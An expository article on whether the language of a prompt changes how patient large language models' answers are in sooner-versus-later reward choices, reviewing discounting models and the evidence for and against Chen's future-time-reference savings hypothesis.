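# Query language and patience in large language models: testing the future-time-reference hypothesis on machine answers

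## Choosing between sooner and later rewards, and asking a language model to choose

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) defines intertemporal choices as decisions that trade off costs and benefits arising at different times. One such choice is between 1,000 tokens in one month, the smaller-sooner option, and 1,250 tokens in thirteen months, the larger-later option. The tokens are an experimental currency, which avoids converting dollars into kroner or yen. Waiting the extra twelve months earns 25%, so someone who discounts the future at a yearly rate above 25% should take the 1,000 tokens, and someone with a lower rate should wait. Patience here means the tendency to choose the larger-later option.

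Economists have put choices like this to people for more than forty years. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, put this one and 62 others to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two large language models from OpenAI. Some languages, such as English, generally require speakers to mark the future in the verb ("it will rain tomorrow"), while others, such as German, allow the present tense. A hypothesis from economics is that speakers of the first kind of language are less patient. Goli and Singh asked their questions in 22 languages and reported the same pattern in the models' answers. Does the language of a question change how patient a model's answers are, and if so, is the cause grammar or something else that changes with the language?

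### Two discounting formulas

To compare rewards at different dates, economists convert each into its value today. The exponential formula is

V = r / (1 + δ)^(d/12)

where r is the reward, d is the wait in months and δ is the yearly discount rate. Take δ = 1, a rate of 100% a year. The 1,250 tokens in thirteen months are then worth 1,250 / 2^(13/12), or about 590 tokens today, and the 1,000 tokens in one month are worth about 944. The sooner option wins easily. At δ = 0.10 the values are about 1,127 and 992, and waiting wins. A higher δ therefore means less patience. (Many economists, among them Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, use the same letter for the discount *factor*, which is 1/(1 + δ) in the notation here, so that a high δ in their formulas means more patience.)

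Psychologists more often use a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the reward, D is the wait in days and k sets how steeply value falls. The Kirby task, a standard questionnaire, has 27 choices between money today and more money later. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), a comparison of the United States and Japan, gives a typical item: $80 today or $85 in 157 days. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) puts k at about 0.013 for people. At that value, the $85 is worth 85 / (1 + 0.013 × 157), or about $28 today. Only someone with a k below about 0.0004 would wait for it.

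The formulas differ in how value falls with delay, as well as in their units. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value in every year of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, the fraction lost each day shrinks as the delay grows, so the δ that matches a given k depends on the length of the delay. When k is 0.013, the matching δ is about 4.7 for a one-year wait and above 50 for a thirty-day wait.

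Hyperbolic discounting can also reverse a preference when both payments are delayed equally. With the same k, $100 today beats $110 in thirty days, which is worth only $79. If both payments are pushed back a year, the $110 is worth more, at $17.93 today against $17.41 for the $100. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because the comparison depends only on the gap between the two dates.

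Researchers disagree about which formula describes people better. Cohen and colleagues count it as a canonical finding that people demand a lower yearly return for longer waits, as the hyperbolic formula predicts. But Harrison, Lau and Williams (2001), in *Estimating Individual Discount Rates in Denmark*, found constant rates over horizons from six months to three years in a representative sample of 268 Danes, with real money at stake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it an open question whether the human formula fits language models at all.

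### Present bias, and why the sooner reward also waits

People often give extra weight to immediate rewards. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) gives the example of someone who chooses ice cream over kale for today, but kale over ice cream for tomorrow. The most common model of this, present bias, multiplies the value of everything later by a factor β, which is less than one, in addition to ordinary discounting.

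Suppose a person with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.10 is offered 1,000 tokens now or 1,250 in a year. The person values the later reward at 0.7 × 1,136, or about 795, and takes the 1,000. If both rewards are delayed by a month, β applies to both and cancels out of the comparison, so the person chooses the later reward. An experimenter who saw only the choice with an immediate reward would wrongly conclude that δ was above 25%.

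This is why Goli and Singh placed even the sooner reward one month away. Harrison and colleagues did the same with their Danish subjects for a more practical reason. A future payment involves some trouble and some risk that the experimenter never pays. If only one of the two options involves that trouble and risk, they distort the estimated discount rate.

The precaution may not matter much for money. Cohen and colleagues report that adding a delay to both options usually has weak effects on choices about money and much stronger effects on choices about food or work. In one experiment they cite, the estimate of β was 0.97 for money and 0.90 for effort.

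### From a grid of choices to a discount rate

A single choice gives only a bound on δ. Whoever takes the 1,250 tokens has a δ of 25% or less. Harrison and colleagues narrowed the bound by raising the later payment in steps and looking for the point where each person switched. Someone who refuses a 10% return over the interval and accepts 11% has a discount rate between the two.

Real answers are noisier than this. People contradict themselves, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. Goli and Singh therefore used a rule that turns values into probabilities:

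P(sooner) = V_sooner^(1/μ) / (V_sooner^(1/μ) + V_later^(1/μ))

The noise parameter μ controls how closely choices follow values. As μ approaches zero, the chooser picks the more valuable option every time, and as μ grows very large, the chooser becomes equally likely to pick either option, whatever the amounts.

The rule is simpler when we write the later reward in terms of its yearly rate of return, i. The ratio V_sooner / V_later then equals ((1 + δ)/(1 + i))^(g/12), where g is the gap between the two dates in months. When i equals δ, the ratio is one and the two options are equally likely to be chosen. With μ at 0.2 and a gap of twelve months, the probability of choosing the sooner reward, 1,000 tokens in one month, is as follows.

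| Yearly rate offered | Larger-later reward | P(sooner) if δ = 0.25 | P(sooner) if δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,050 | 71% | 96% |
| 10% | 1,100 | 65% | 95% |
| 25% | 1,250 | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 29% | 81% |
| 75% | 1,750 | 16% | 66% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 200% | 3,000 | 1% | 12% |

Estimation works backwards from the answers to δ and μ. The experimenter collects answers at many rates and gaps (Goli and Singh used seven rates and nine gaps, giving 63 choices) and searches for the δ and μ that make those answers most probable. Suppose a model gets the 25% question ten times and picks the sooner option nine times. The log-likelihood of those answers (the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities) is about −3.3 if δ is 1 and −6.9 if δ is 0.25, so the higher rate fits them better. The estimate is the δ and μ that maximise the total log-likelihood over the whole grid. Roughly,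 the rate at which answers split evenly determines δ, and the sharpness of the switch around that rate determines μ.

The method returns a number even when the answers don't change as the offered rate rises, but that number means little because there is no switch to locate. The formula also assumes that 2,000 tokens are exactly twice as good as 1,000. If someone values the second thousand less than the first, the formula overstates δ because it counts some of their indifference to the extra tokens as reluctance to wait.

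### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, unrelated to the tokens offered as payment. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every text token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the answer must be only "(1)" or "(2)", the choice depends only on the probabilities of one or two text tokens.

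How the software picks a token depends on a setting called the temperature, which divides the log-odds between candidates. Suppose a model gives "(1)" a probability of 80% and "(2)" 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the split is about 67 to 33, at temperature 0.5 it is about 94 to 6, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the likelier token, "(1)". Goli and Singh sampled at temperature 1. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took their main measurements at temperature 0 on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found the same qualitative pattern when they repeated them with random sampling.

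Temperature plays the same mathematical role as μ in the choice rule. If a model's answers follow that rule, doubling the temperature doubles the estimated μ and leaves δ unchanged. It also pulls the split on each question towards 50–50, which changes the overall share of larger-later answers. Studies that report only this share are therefore not directly comparable if they used different temperatures.

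The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it written by people and some of it about saving, interest and waiting. Then they tune it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the better-rated kinds more likely. Tuning may matter for choices over time. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models classic psychology questions about preferences and found that more advanced models answered more like people, including in their biases. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched the human majority on four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 matched it on one. They conjecture that human feedback is part of the reason, but did not test this.

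A prompt can also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer. Every new token depends on all the text before it, so a paragraph about inflation or urgent bills changes the probability that the model answers "(1)". The direction of the change is hard to predict. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that written reasoning shifted a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) towards immediate rewards and a model with 8 billion parameters towards later ones.

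### What "the model is patient" can mean

Models receive no reward in these tests and do no waiting. Cohen and colleagues see little evidence that people choose differently between sooner and later rewards when the money is real, although many of the comparisons are small, so hypothetical questions are not a problem in themselves. But researchers can check people's hypothetical answers against a paid version of the experiment. They have only the answer when they test a model, and "the model is patient" can mean at least three things.

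The most modest reading is that the answers show a stable regularity, which δ or k summarises. This reading requires no claim about what the model wants, but the regularity must hold when the wording, the order of the options or the setting changes, and often it doesn't. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured k below 0.005 in language models, several times more patient than people, but also found that the preference was unstable across contexts. In one test they offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and in some prompts they set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Their main test model, a small version of Qwen3, still picked the ten-year option about half the time, largely depending on its position in the list. The strongest of the 30 models they tested chose coherently in 95 to 100% of cases, so not all language models fail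 this way.

Another reading is that the models are imitating people. Goli and Singh told the models to assume they were survey participants paid in tokens, so their answers are arguably guesses at what such participants would say. Those guesses can change with the kind of participant described. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that some reasoning models chose later rewards when a prompt called for a future-oriented decision-maker, but adapted only partly to different identities and places. If imitations are judged by their accuracy and German speakers really were more patient than English speakers, a model that answered more patiently in German would be correctly reflecting that difference.

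A model's answer can also be advice. Mráz and Shenk wrote their money questions in the voice of a user who has an offer and wants to know which option to take. Good advice depends less on anyone's patience than on what else the user could do with the money. Harrison and colleagues describe a person who discounts at 30% a year but can borrow at 14%. She should accept any delayed payment that returns more than 14%, because she can borrow to spend now and repay the loan when the payment arrives. If the 1,250 tokens were money, she should wait for them even though she is impatient. Borrowing costs differ between countries, so an adviser who guesses the user's country from the language of the question has a reason unrelated to grammar to answer differently.

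## Weak and strong future-time reference, and the savings hypothesis

Where an English speaker says "It will rain tomorrow", a Dutch speaker can say *Morgen regent het*, literally "tomorrow rains it", with the verb in the present tense. Future-time reference, or FTR, is the linguistic term for any way of speaking about future events. The economist M. Keith Chen divided languages into weak-FTR and strong-FTR. According to *Not When But Whether* (Robertson and Roberts, 2023), he defined a weak-FTR language as one that does not oblige its speakers to use the future tense in predictions, and a strong-FTR language as any other. Chen's savings hypothesis is that having to use the future tense makes speakers of strong-FTR languages less patient.

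The French, German and Finnish sentences below come from *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (Chen, 2011), the working paper that set out the hypothesis.

| Language | Prediction | Word for word | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | It will rain tomorrow | | strong |
| French | Il fera froid demain | it will-make cold tomorrow | strong |
| Dutch | Morgen regent het | tomorrow rains it | weak |
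| German | Morgen ist es kalt | tomorrow is it cold | weak |
| Finnish | Huomenna on kylmää | tomorrow is cold | weak |
| Mandarin | Míngtiān xià yǔ | tomorrow fall rain | weak |

The Mandarin verb has no tense, so only the word for "tomorrow" places the rain in the future. Mandarin speakers can always name the time with an adverb. They can also add *huì*, a word close in meaning to "will", but the grammar doesn't oblige them to mark the verb. The blog post *'Futureless' languages?* (2013) explains why the publicity for a talk by Chen was wrong to describe some languages as having no concept for the future.

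### Why only predictions count

English speakers often use the present tense for the future, as in "The Bears play at 7pm" and "I'm away next weekend." Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Language and economic behaviour*, explain why the definition excludes such sentences. The first describes a schedule and the second an intention, and even strong-FTR languages commonly allow the present tense for these. All European languages allow it for known schedules, so a test that counted schedules would class them all as weak-FTR. Predictions separate the languages better. For example, "The Bears win at 7pm" is wrong in English because a win is a prediction and can't be scheduled.

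The German sentence *Es regnet morgen* ("it rains tomorrow") illustrates weak FTR better than *Ich gehe morgen ins Kino* ("I go tomorrow to-the cinema"), because it makes a prediction, while the cinema sentence states an intention. English speakers can also use a present-tense verb for intentions, as in "I'm going to the cinema tomorrow", so the cinema sentence doesn't show a difference between the two languages.

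Future marking also depends on the type of clause. Much of the European evidence comes from a questionnaire that gave people a situation and a sentence with uninflected verbs to translate. In an item that Chen reproduces in *The Impact of Language on Economic Behavior*, a set of slides, a boy is expecting some money. The English answer is "If the boy gets the money, he will buy a present for the girl." Both events are in the future, but English speakers mark only the one in the main clause. So the marking Chen calls "obligatory" is obligatory only in main-clause predictions, which are a small part of what people say about the future.

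### From a region of Europe to 129 languages

The questionnaire was part of EUROTYP, a research programme that the European Science Foundation sponsored from 1990 to 1994. About a hundred linguists took part, and Östen Dahl led the group on tense and aspect. In separate chapters of the group's final volume, Dahl and Rolf Thieroff described an area of northern Europe whose languages lack a fully grammatical future tense. Dahl called these languages "futureless". They include Finnish and its relatives, and all the Germanic languages except English.

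Chen's largest survey covered 79 countries, so he had to classify languages from far outside Europe. He extended the distinction to them using other comparative studies of tense and, for several African languages such as Akan, Igbo and Yoruba, individual grammars. By the time the article appeared in 2013, he had sorted 129 languages into two classes.

In the comments under Chen's *Whorfian Economics*, a February 2012 guest post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Dahl objected to the way Chen had used his work. Dahl wrote that he had never divided even the European languages into two groups, and that neither he nor Thieroff had given criteria that anyone could easily apply to the rest of the world. Chen's draft had attributed the term "strong FTR" to linguists, but Dahl could find it only in Chen's paper.

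Dahl's other complaint matters for how researchers group languages. Languages mark the future in many separate ways, and published grammars often lack the details, so his worldwide survey with Viveka Velupillai recorded only whether each language has an inflected future, such as the French *fera*. By that criterion English belongs with German and Dutch, because "will" is a separate word. A researcher who compares languages with and without a future tense can therefore get different groups, and possibly a different result, depending on the criterion.

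### Hard cases

The classification of English is disputed. In Language Log's *Keith Chen, Whorfian economist*, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum had no confidence that English is a strong-FTR language. He offered sentences such as "Meg's mother arrives tomorrow" and "If the phone rings, don't answer it," in which present-tense verbs refer to future events. He asked how good the facts could be for languages that few people have studied if they were shaky for English.

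Chen replied that the label reflected a real contrast. In 1985 the linguist Bernard Comrie had put German and Finnish at one end of a continuum and English at the other. Bridget Copley had observed in 2009 that English speakers can use the present tense for a future event only if people can plan that kind of event, a restriction that German lacks. Pullum's examples fit that account, because Meg's mother can plan her arrival and the phone rings in an if-clause, so neither sentence is a main-clause prediction. Chen seems right that English and German differ, but Comrie described a continuum, and a two-way code omits the positions between its ends.

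Pullum's more serious point was that "will" is a modal verb (a verb like "may" or "must") with several uses besides the future. Chen accepted that there was substantial evidence for this. Robertson and Roberts add that English grammar requires someone predicting tonight's game to choose a modal verb, and that the choice expresses how likely the win is. The speaker can say that the Bears will, may, might, could or should win. The modal account, the rival explanation of Chen's findings, starts from this observation.

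Languages with an optional future form are hard to classify for a different reason. German speakers can mark the future with *werden*, and the coding depends on this being optional. Chen checked this against online weather forecasts, which consist largely of predictions, and reported that no verbs in the Dutch and German forecasts carried a future marker. The linguist Jason Merchant, commenting under Language Log's *Keith Chen at TED* (2013), praised the method but doubted the zero counts. He found one future marker in five on a Dutch-language page and heard at least three in a German broadcast. Another commenter heard none in more than two minutes of a different German forecast, and pointed out that *werden* is easy to miscount because it also means "to become". Merchant still thought that both languages clearly differed from Greek, though less sharply than Chen's numbers suggested.

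The same forecasts gave very different figures for Brazilian and European Portuguese. Brazilian forecasters readily write that the sun *aparece* ("appears") on Saturday, while this unmarked form is much less common in Portugal. Chen said he had no good explanation. Evidently, speakers of what is usually considered one language can differ considerably in how often they mark the future.

This gap between obligation and frequency is a problem for the theory as well as for the coding. A commenter on Chen's post objected that Italians mostly use the present tense for the future in speech, as in *L'anno prossimo vado in Canada* ("next year I go to Canada"). That sentence states an intention, so it doesn't show that Chen misclassified Italian. But if a habit of marking the future changes how people think, the effect should depend on how often they mark it in all their talk about the future, including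 plans and schedules, and Chen's code records only whether they must mark it in predictions.

Languages without tense are easy to code as weak, since they have no future tense that speakers could be required to use. But this puts very different grammars in the weak class. German speakers have to mark the past, for example, while Mandarin speakers don't. Pullum also brought up the Pirahã of Brazil, whose language has no future marking. If Chen's hypothesis is right, they should be unusually careful to provide for the future, yet they store little food and make only a few days' worth of manioc flour at a time. One small society can't refute a claim about averages, particularly when its way of life differs from that of savers in Switzerland in so many other respects. The example does show that comparing whole societies provides little evidence about the effect of grammar.

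Chen's broader answer to doubts about the coding was statistical. Noise in the coding should make a real link look weaker, so the true link is probably stronger than the measured one. If the two classes are equally large and a coder puts a fraction e of the speakers in each into the wrong one, the measured difference in saving is (1 − 2e) times the true difference. With 20% of speakers in the wrong class, the measured difference is 60% of the true one, and if the coder had assigned classes by flipping a coin, it would be zero.

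But this holds only if the mistakes are unrelated to saving. If a coder wrongly puts all the languages of a thrifty region in the weak class, the measured difference grows. The coding may also capture some other feature of these languages or their speakers, as one commenter pointed out to Chen, in which case the correlation is with that feature.

### How grammar is supposed to affect saving

The hypothesis has four steps.

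1. A strong-FTR language obliges its speakers to mark the future in predictions.
2. Because they have to mark it, they habitually attend to the difference between present and future.
3. This habit changes their beliefs about when a future reward will arrive.
4. Given those beliefs, the reward is worth less to them today, so they save less.

For the second step, Chen relied on the linguist Roman Jakobson, who held that speakers of any language can convey anything they like, so languages differ mainly in what speakers have to convey. In Chen's example, a colleague asks why he missed lunch. In English he has to say that he *went* to a seminar. In Mandarin he can say that he *go* (*qù*) to a seminar, because the context makes the time clear. English speakers therefore have to attend to time in every such sentence, unlike Mandarin speakers.

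The third step could go in either direction. Pullum found it just as easy to believe that people whose grammar requires them to mark the future would worry about it more and save more. To get his prediction, Chen needs a specific account of how marking the future changes beliefs, and he has proposed two.

Under the **distance mechanism**, future marking makes events seem further away. Chen's 2011 draft states the hypothesis in this form. Robertson, Roberts and colleagues trace the reasoning to the immediacy of the present tense, which writers often use to make past action vivid. Someone who regularly describes future events in the present tense might likewise feel that those events are close.

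Under the **precision mechanism**, future marking makes beliefs about timing more exact. A language with a future tense divides time into past, present and future, and a language without one divides it into the past and everything else. Speakers with the finer division may then hold a more definite belief about when a reward will come. (Mandarin fits this badly, since its speakers don't have to separate off the past either.)

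Chen argues that an exact belief about the date makes people less patient because value is a strictly convex function of the date, falling steeply at first and then levelling off as the delay grows. Arriving early therefore adds more value than arriving late by the same amount takes away.

Suppose a person with a yearly discount rate δ of 1 expects 1,000 tokens in exactly twelve months. Those tokens are worth 500 today. Another person with the same δ thinks they will come in either six months or eighteen, with equal probability. Tokens that come in six months are worth 707 today, which is 207 more than 500, and tokens that come in eighteen are worth 354, which is only 146 less. The average is 530, so the vaguer belief makes the reward worth 6% more, although both people expect the same wait on average.

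Chen's full model uses a bell curve of possible dates instead of two. If the average wait is m years and the standard deviation is σ years, the value under exponential discounting is

V = r × e^(−ρm + ρ²σ²/2), where ρ = ln(1 + δ)

The distance mechanism gives strong-FTR speakers a larger m, and the precision mechanism gives them a smaller σ. Either change lowers V, but the size of the effect can differ greatly. At a δ of 0.10, the 1,000 tokens in twelve months are worth 909. If the wait feels two months longer, they are worth 895. If the wait still feels like twelve months on average but the person is unsure of the date, with a σ of six months, they are worth 910, about one token more than if the date were certain. Precision matters much more for people who discount steeply, because its effect grows with the square of ρ. For someone with an ordinary discount rate, even a large difference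 in precision should barely affect saving.

These calculations apply to saving, where people give up money today and only the reward lies in the future. In Goli and Singh's questions, the sooner reward also lies in the future. If future marking made both rewards feel two months further off, the choice would not change under exponential discounting. Equal uncertainty about the two dates would not change it either. The hypothesis predicts a difference in these questions only if future marking stretches the gap between the dates, or reduces uncertainty about the later date more than about the sooner one. If a gap of twelve months felt like fourteen, someone with a δ of 25% would choose like someone with a δ of about 30%.

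### Chen's evidence

Chen compared grammar directly with behaviour and did not measure the steps between them, attention and beliefs about timing. His main source was the World Values Survey, which asked people between 1994 and 2007 which language they spoke at home and whether they had saved money that year. He left out immigrants and compared people only with speakers of a different language who had the same country, age, sex, income bracket, education, marital status, number of children and religion. These categories allow 1.4 billion combinations, so most respondents have no match and drop out of the analysis.

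The 2011 draft reports its results as odds ratios. When Chen matched people only by age and sex, the odds that a strong-FTR speaker had saved were 0.46 times those of a weak-FTR speaker, among about 152,000 observations. When he also matched them by country, survey wave, income and education, the ratio rose to 0.72, which removed more than half of the association (measured in log odds). Adding the family variables and two questions about attitudes gave a ratio of 0.70, from 23,658 observations. At that ratio, if half of the weak-FTR speakers in a matched group saved, about 41% of the strong-FTR speakers would have saved. Chen describes this difference as weak-FTR speakers being 30% more likely to save.

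That is a very large effect for a grammatical rule. In the same regression, being unemployed multiplied the odds of saving by 0.69. It is hard to believe that saying "will" in predictions reduces saving as much as unemployment does, so the size of the estimate is a reason to suspect that language is a proxy for something else.

The matched comparison also draws on only eight countries. Chen's guest post lists them as the ones with enough native speakers of both kinds of language: Belgium, Burkina Faso, Estonia, Ethiopia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Singapore and Switzerland. He found an effect of similar size and the same direction in each, which makes it less likely that one unusual country explains the result. But even tens of thousands of respondents are much weaker evidence when the contrasts between languages come from so few countries. Dahl also questioned the figures for Nigeria. Chen's table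 listed speakers of English, Hausa and Igbo as 70% of the population, while Dahl put the true share at no more than 30%.

For wealth and health, Chen used a survey of retired households in 13 European countries. It did not record the language spoken at home, so he used the language in which each household chose to answer. Weak-FTR households had about €170,000 more in assets by retirement. Their members were 24% less likely to have smoked heavily, 29% more likely to be physically active and 13% less likely to be obese. The published version, *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (Chen, 2013), adds safer sex to the list. Smoking and exercise are useful additions because they involve effort or pleasure now and an effect on health later, without any interest rate. But a single cultural difference between two language groups could affect all of these habits at once, so they are not independent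 tests of the grammar.

Chen also compared countries, using the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and Russia. Countries with weak-FTR languages saved an extra 6% of GDP a year on average. Within each language class, Chen found that southern Europeans saved more than northern Europeans, contrary to their reputations. The data go back to 1970, but each country's language score stays fixed, so the decades of observations add little to what is effectively a comparison of 35 countries.

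Chen tested whether thrifty cultures just happen to speak weak-FTR languages, using a survey question on whether thrift is an important thing to teach children. People who said yes had 1.11 times the odds of saving, but answers to the question were almost uncorrelated with language type, and including them left the language effect unchanged. He concluded that language affects saving through some channel other than conscious attitudes to it.

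That rules out less than it seems to, because one question about raising children is a very rough measure of a culture's saving habits. Merchant made the same complaint about the matched comparisons. Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians with the same income and family size still differ in family culture and norms of behaviour, and these differences closely follow the language border. He suggested looking for people who share a background but came to speak different languages, such as Ethiopian immigrants who settled in the Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parts of Belgium.

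## Does future marking make people less patient?

German, Dutch and Swedish all allow the present tense in predictions, and all three descend from one language. Their speakers may also have inherited habits of saving from shared ancestors. If so, the link between weak-FTR grammar and thrift in these three languages is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, and Chen's original analysis did not account for it.

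### Languages with common ancestors

Suppose a thrifty community with a weak-FTR language splits over the centuries into ten communities, and a community of spenders with a strong-FTR language also splits into ten. If they all keep their grammar and their habits, all twenty will fit the hypothesis that weak-FTR speakers save more. If the twenty were independent and divided ten and ten on each trait, a perfect fit would occur by chance once in 184,756 times. But they descend from only two independent communities, and two communities that differ in both traits would fit the hypothesis by chance half the time.

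Chen worked on the problem himself with two researchers who study how languages evolve. In *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, Roberts, Winters and Chen (2015) went back to the World Values Survey and fitted a model that gave each country, language family and linguistic area its own level of saving. The model also let the link between grammar and saving be stronger in some groups than in others.

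In the survey data that Chen had used, which end in 2009, the estimated odds of saving were 1.5 times as high for speakers of weak-FTR languages. But adding grammar to the model barely improved its fit (p = 0.10). Including a new wave of the survey, from 2010 to 2014, lowered the odds ratio to 1.3 and raised the p-value to 0.28. The link was highly significant (p = 0.0002) only in a model that forced it to be equally strong everywhere, and that model fitted the data significantly worse.

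Their estimates also changed suspiciously as the survey grew. The table shows them as odds ratios, next to the estimates for having a job.

| Survey years | Odds of saving, weak-FTR against strong-FTR | Odds of saving, employed against unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.05 | 1.72 |
| 1995–2009 | 1.51 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2014 | 1.30 | 1.84 |

The employment estimate stabilizes as the data accumulate, while the grammar estimate keeps falling after 2004. Small samples tend to produce extreme values, and the early samples were unusual in some ways. Before 2010, for example, none of the Dutch speakers in the survey lived in the Netherlands. The new wave added 1,747 who did.

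Roberts and colleagues also ran eight other tests on the data up to 2009, and six supported Chen's hypothesis. In one, they repeatedly drew samples in which every language came from a different family, and speakers of strong-FTR languages had the lower saving rate in 99% of the draws. In another, they replaced future marking with each of 192 other linguistic features, and only two predicted saving better than future marking did. Roberts and Winters had expected the correlation to be spurious and were surprised that it held up so well.

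Both tests that failed to support Chen compared languages only within the same family. These comparisons hold much of the shared history constant, so they matter more than the six-to-two count suggests. They also have little statistical power, since some families contributed only three languages. Still, in one family the trend was the opposite of what Chen predicted, and the overall link seemed to come mainly from Indo-European languages and from Europe. The test with 192 features makes it unlikely that an arbitrary grammatical feature would have done as well as future marking. It can't rule out that future marking happens to distinguish northern Europe, whose inhabitants save more for other reasons. Roberts and colleagues concluded that experiments would be more informative than further surveys of this kind.

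### Two languages in one town

Neighbours who speak different languages but live under the same laws make a better comparison than whole countries. Many people in Switzerland have such neighbours, and Robertson and colleagues cite a study in which German-speaking households there saved more, smoked less and used less credit than French-speaking ones. But households on opposite sides of a language border live in different towns, so language may not be the only difference between them.

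In *Time Preferences Across Language Groups*, Herz, Huber and colleagues (2021) studied German and French speakers at a single secondary school in Murten, a small Swiss town that has been bilingual for centuries. The two groups belong to the same sports clubs, look for work in the same labour market and learn each other's language from the age of eight. The school teaches some classes in German and others in French. In April 2017, 496 of its students, aged 12 to 17, made choices for real money in the language of their classes.

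One list let students choose between 20 Swiss francs in four weeks and a sum today, which ranged from 9 to 20 francs. When the sum was 16 francs, 41% of the students in French classes took it, compared with 22% in German classes. Waiting would have earned them 25% in four weeks, which compounds to more than 1,700% a year. No ordinary discount rate is that high, so the students who took the 16 francs were probably drawn to immediate cash or doubted that they would be paid later. Herz and colleagues tried to remove the doubts with a written guarantee from the university, and they had each student address the envelope the cash would arrive in.

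A second list delayed both payments by four weeks, and the gap between the groups on the same choice shrank from 19 percentage points to 9. Herz and colleagues argue that the savings hypothesis predicts this. French speakers mark the future for payments in both four and eight weeks, and German speakers need not mark it for either, so grammar separates the two dates only when one of them is today. On this reading, future marking should mostly affect present bias and matter much less in questions like Goli and Singh's, which offer no immediate reward.

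The remaining 9-point gap is hard to explain on this account, though it might be consistent with other versions of the hypothesis. These clear figures also come from analyses that Herz and colleagues had not registered in advance. In the registered analysis, the differences in present bias and long-run discounting became statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for the students' backgrounds.

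Herz and colleagues also tested whether the students' patience followed their native language or the language of their classes. If a lifetime of speaking French makes people impatient, native language should be the better predictor, but the language of their classes predicted patience better. Among students who had grown up with both languages, those in French classes were more present-biased than those in German classes. Herz and colleagues cautiously conclude that the language of the moment matters more than long exposure to it. But students in the same section also share teachers and classmates, and they were not randomly assigned to sections. The town's French speakers are also traditionally Catholic, while its German speakers are more often Protestant. Herz and colleagues think religion is an unlikely explanation, partly because it should also follow native language, the weaker predictor.

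Matthias Sutter and three other economists had reported a similar gap in 2018 among primary-school children in an Italian city where about half the inhabitants speak German and half Italian. The German-speaking children were more likely to wait for a larger reward. *Endogenous language use and patience* (Keller, Kiss and Szakál, 2024) reports that the difference remained when Sutter's team controlled for risk attitudes, IQ and family background. The agreement with the Murten result makes it hard to dismiss either finding as chance. But the children came from two communities with separate traditions, so the comparison can't show which part of belonging to a language group matters.

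The same four economists then ran an experiment in Austria that removed the difference between communities. In *The effects of language on patience* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, 2021), they gave 332 people the same real-money choices in German. Participants were randomly assigned instructions that described the future payments in either the present or the future tense, both of which German allows. The tense had no effect on patience. The experiment repeated an earlier one in Chinese, which had also found no effect, and the economists concluded that the savings hypothesis was "not empirically tenable".

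That verdict is too strong, because Chen's claim concerns a habit that people build up over years, and a few verbs in a set of instructions may not be enough to imitate it. The result counts more strongly against the idea that language cues at the moment of choice explain the gap in Murten, at least if the supposed cue is tense.

Keller and colleagues measured the habit of future marking directly. Hungarian speakers can use either the present or the future tense to talk about the future, so the researchers asked nearly 3,500 students to build sentences beginning "At the weekend", "In summer" and "In ten years" from a set of words that included verbs in both tenses. The students also chose between 10,000 forints now and a larger sum in two weeks. Those who preferred the present tense were no more patient than the others. Three sentences are a crude measure of how someone talks, and most of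 the students made their choices without real money at stake. But the sample was large enough for a precise estimate, and if habitual future marking makes people impatient, some effect should arguably appear among people who share a language but differ in the habit.

### Bilinguals who answer in a randomly chosen language

Researchers can avoid comparing different populations, such as Germans and Italians, by randomly assigning bilinguals to a survey language, which makes the two groups alike on average. Keller and colleagues describe one such survey, by Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits, in which bilinguals interviewed in Estonian, a weak-FTR language, expressed more future-oriented attitudes on an environmental issue than those interviewed in Russian, a strong-FTR language.

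Ayres, Kricheli Katz and Regev (2023), in *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior*, applied the method to choices about money. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant had to know one weak-FTR language (German, Dutch or Mandarin) and one strong-FTR language (English, French, Spanish or Hindi). Working in a randomly assigned one of their two languages, participants chose between $3 today and larger sums in a week, ranging from $3.05 to $7. The smallest later sum a participant accepted shows how much extra money they wanted in return for waiting.

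Ayres and colleagues estimated that people asked in a strong-FTR language wanted about 50 cents more (p < 0.001). The difference was similar when they left out any single language or pair of languages, including English, whose classification Pullum had disputed, and the pair of Hindi and Spanish, which participants might associate with poorer economies.

Of the 6,189 people who said they were fluent in both languages, 3,804 finished, and only 717 of those passed short tests in both. Ayres and colleagues then removed inconsistent answers and repeated IP addresses, which left 565 people. Early on, people dropped out at different rates in the two groups. Among those assigned a weak-FTR language, 35% left before answering the payment questions, compared with 30% of those assigned a strong-FTR language. The groups ended up similar in size, but the people left in them may have been less alike than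 random assignment had made them.

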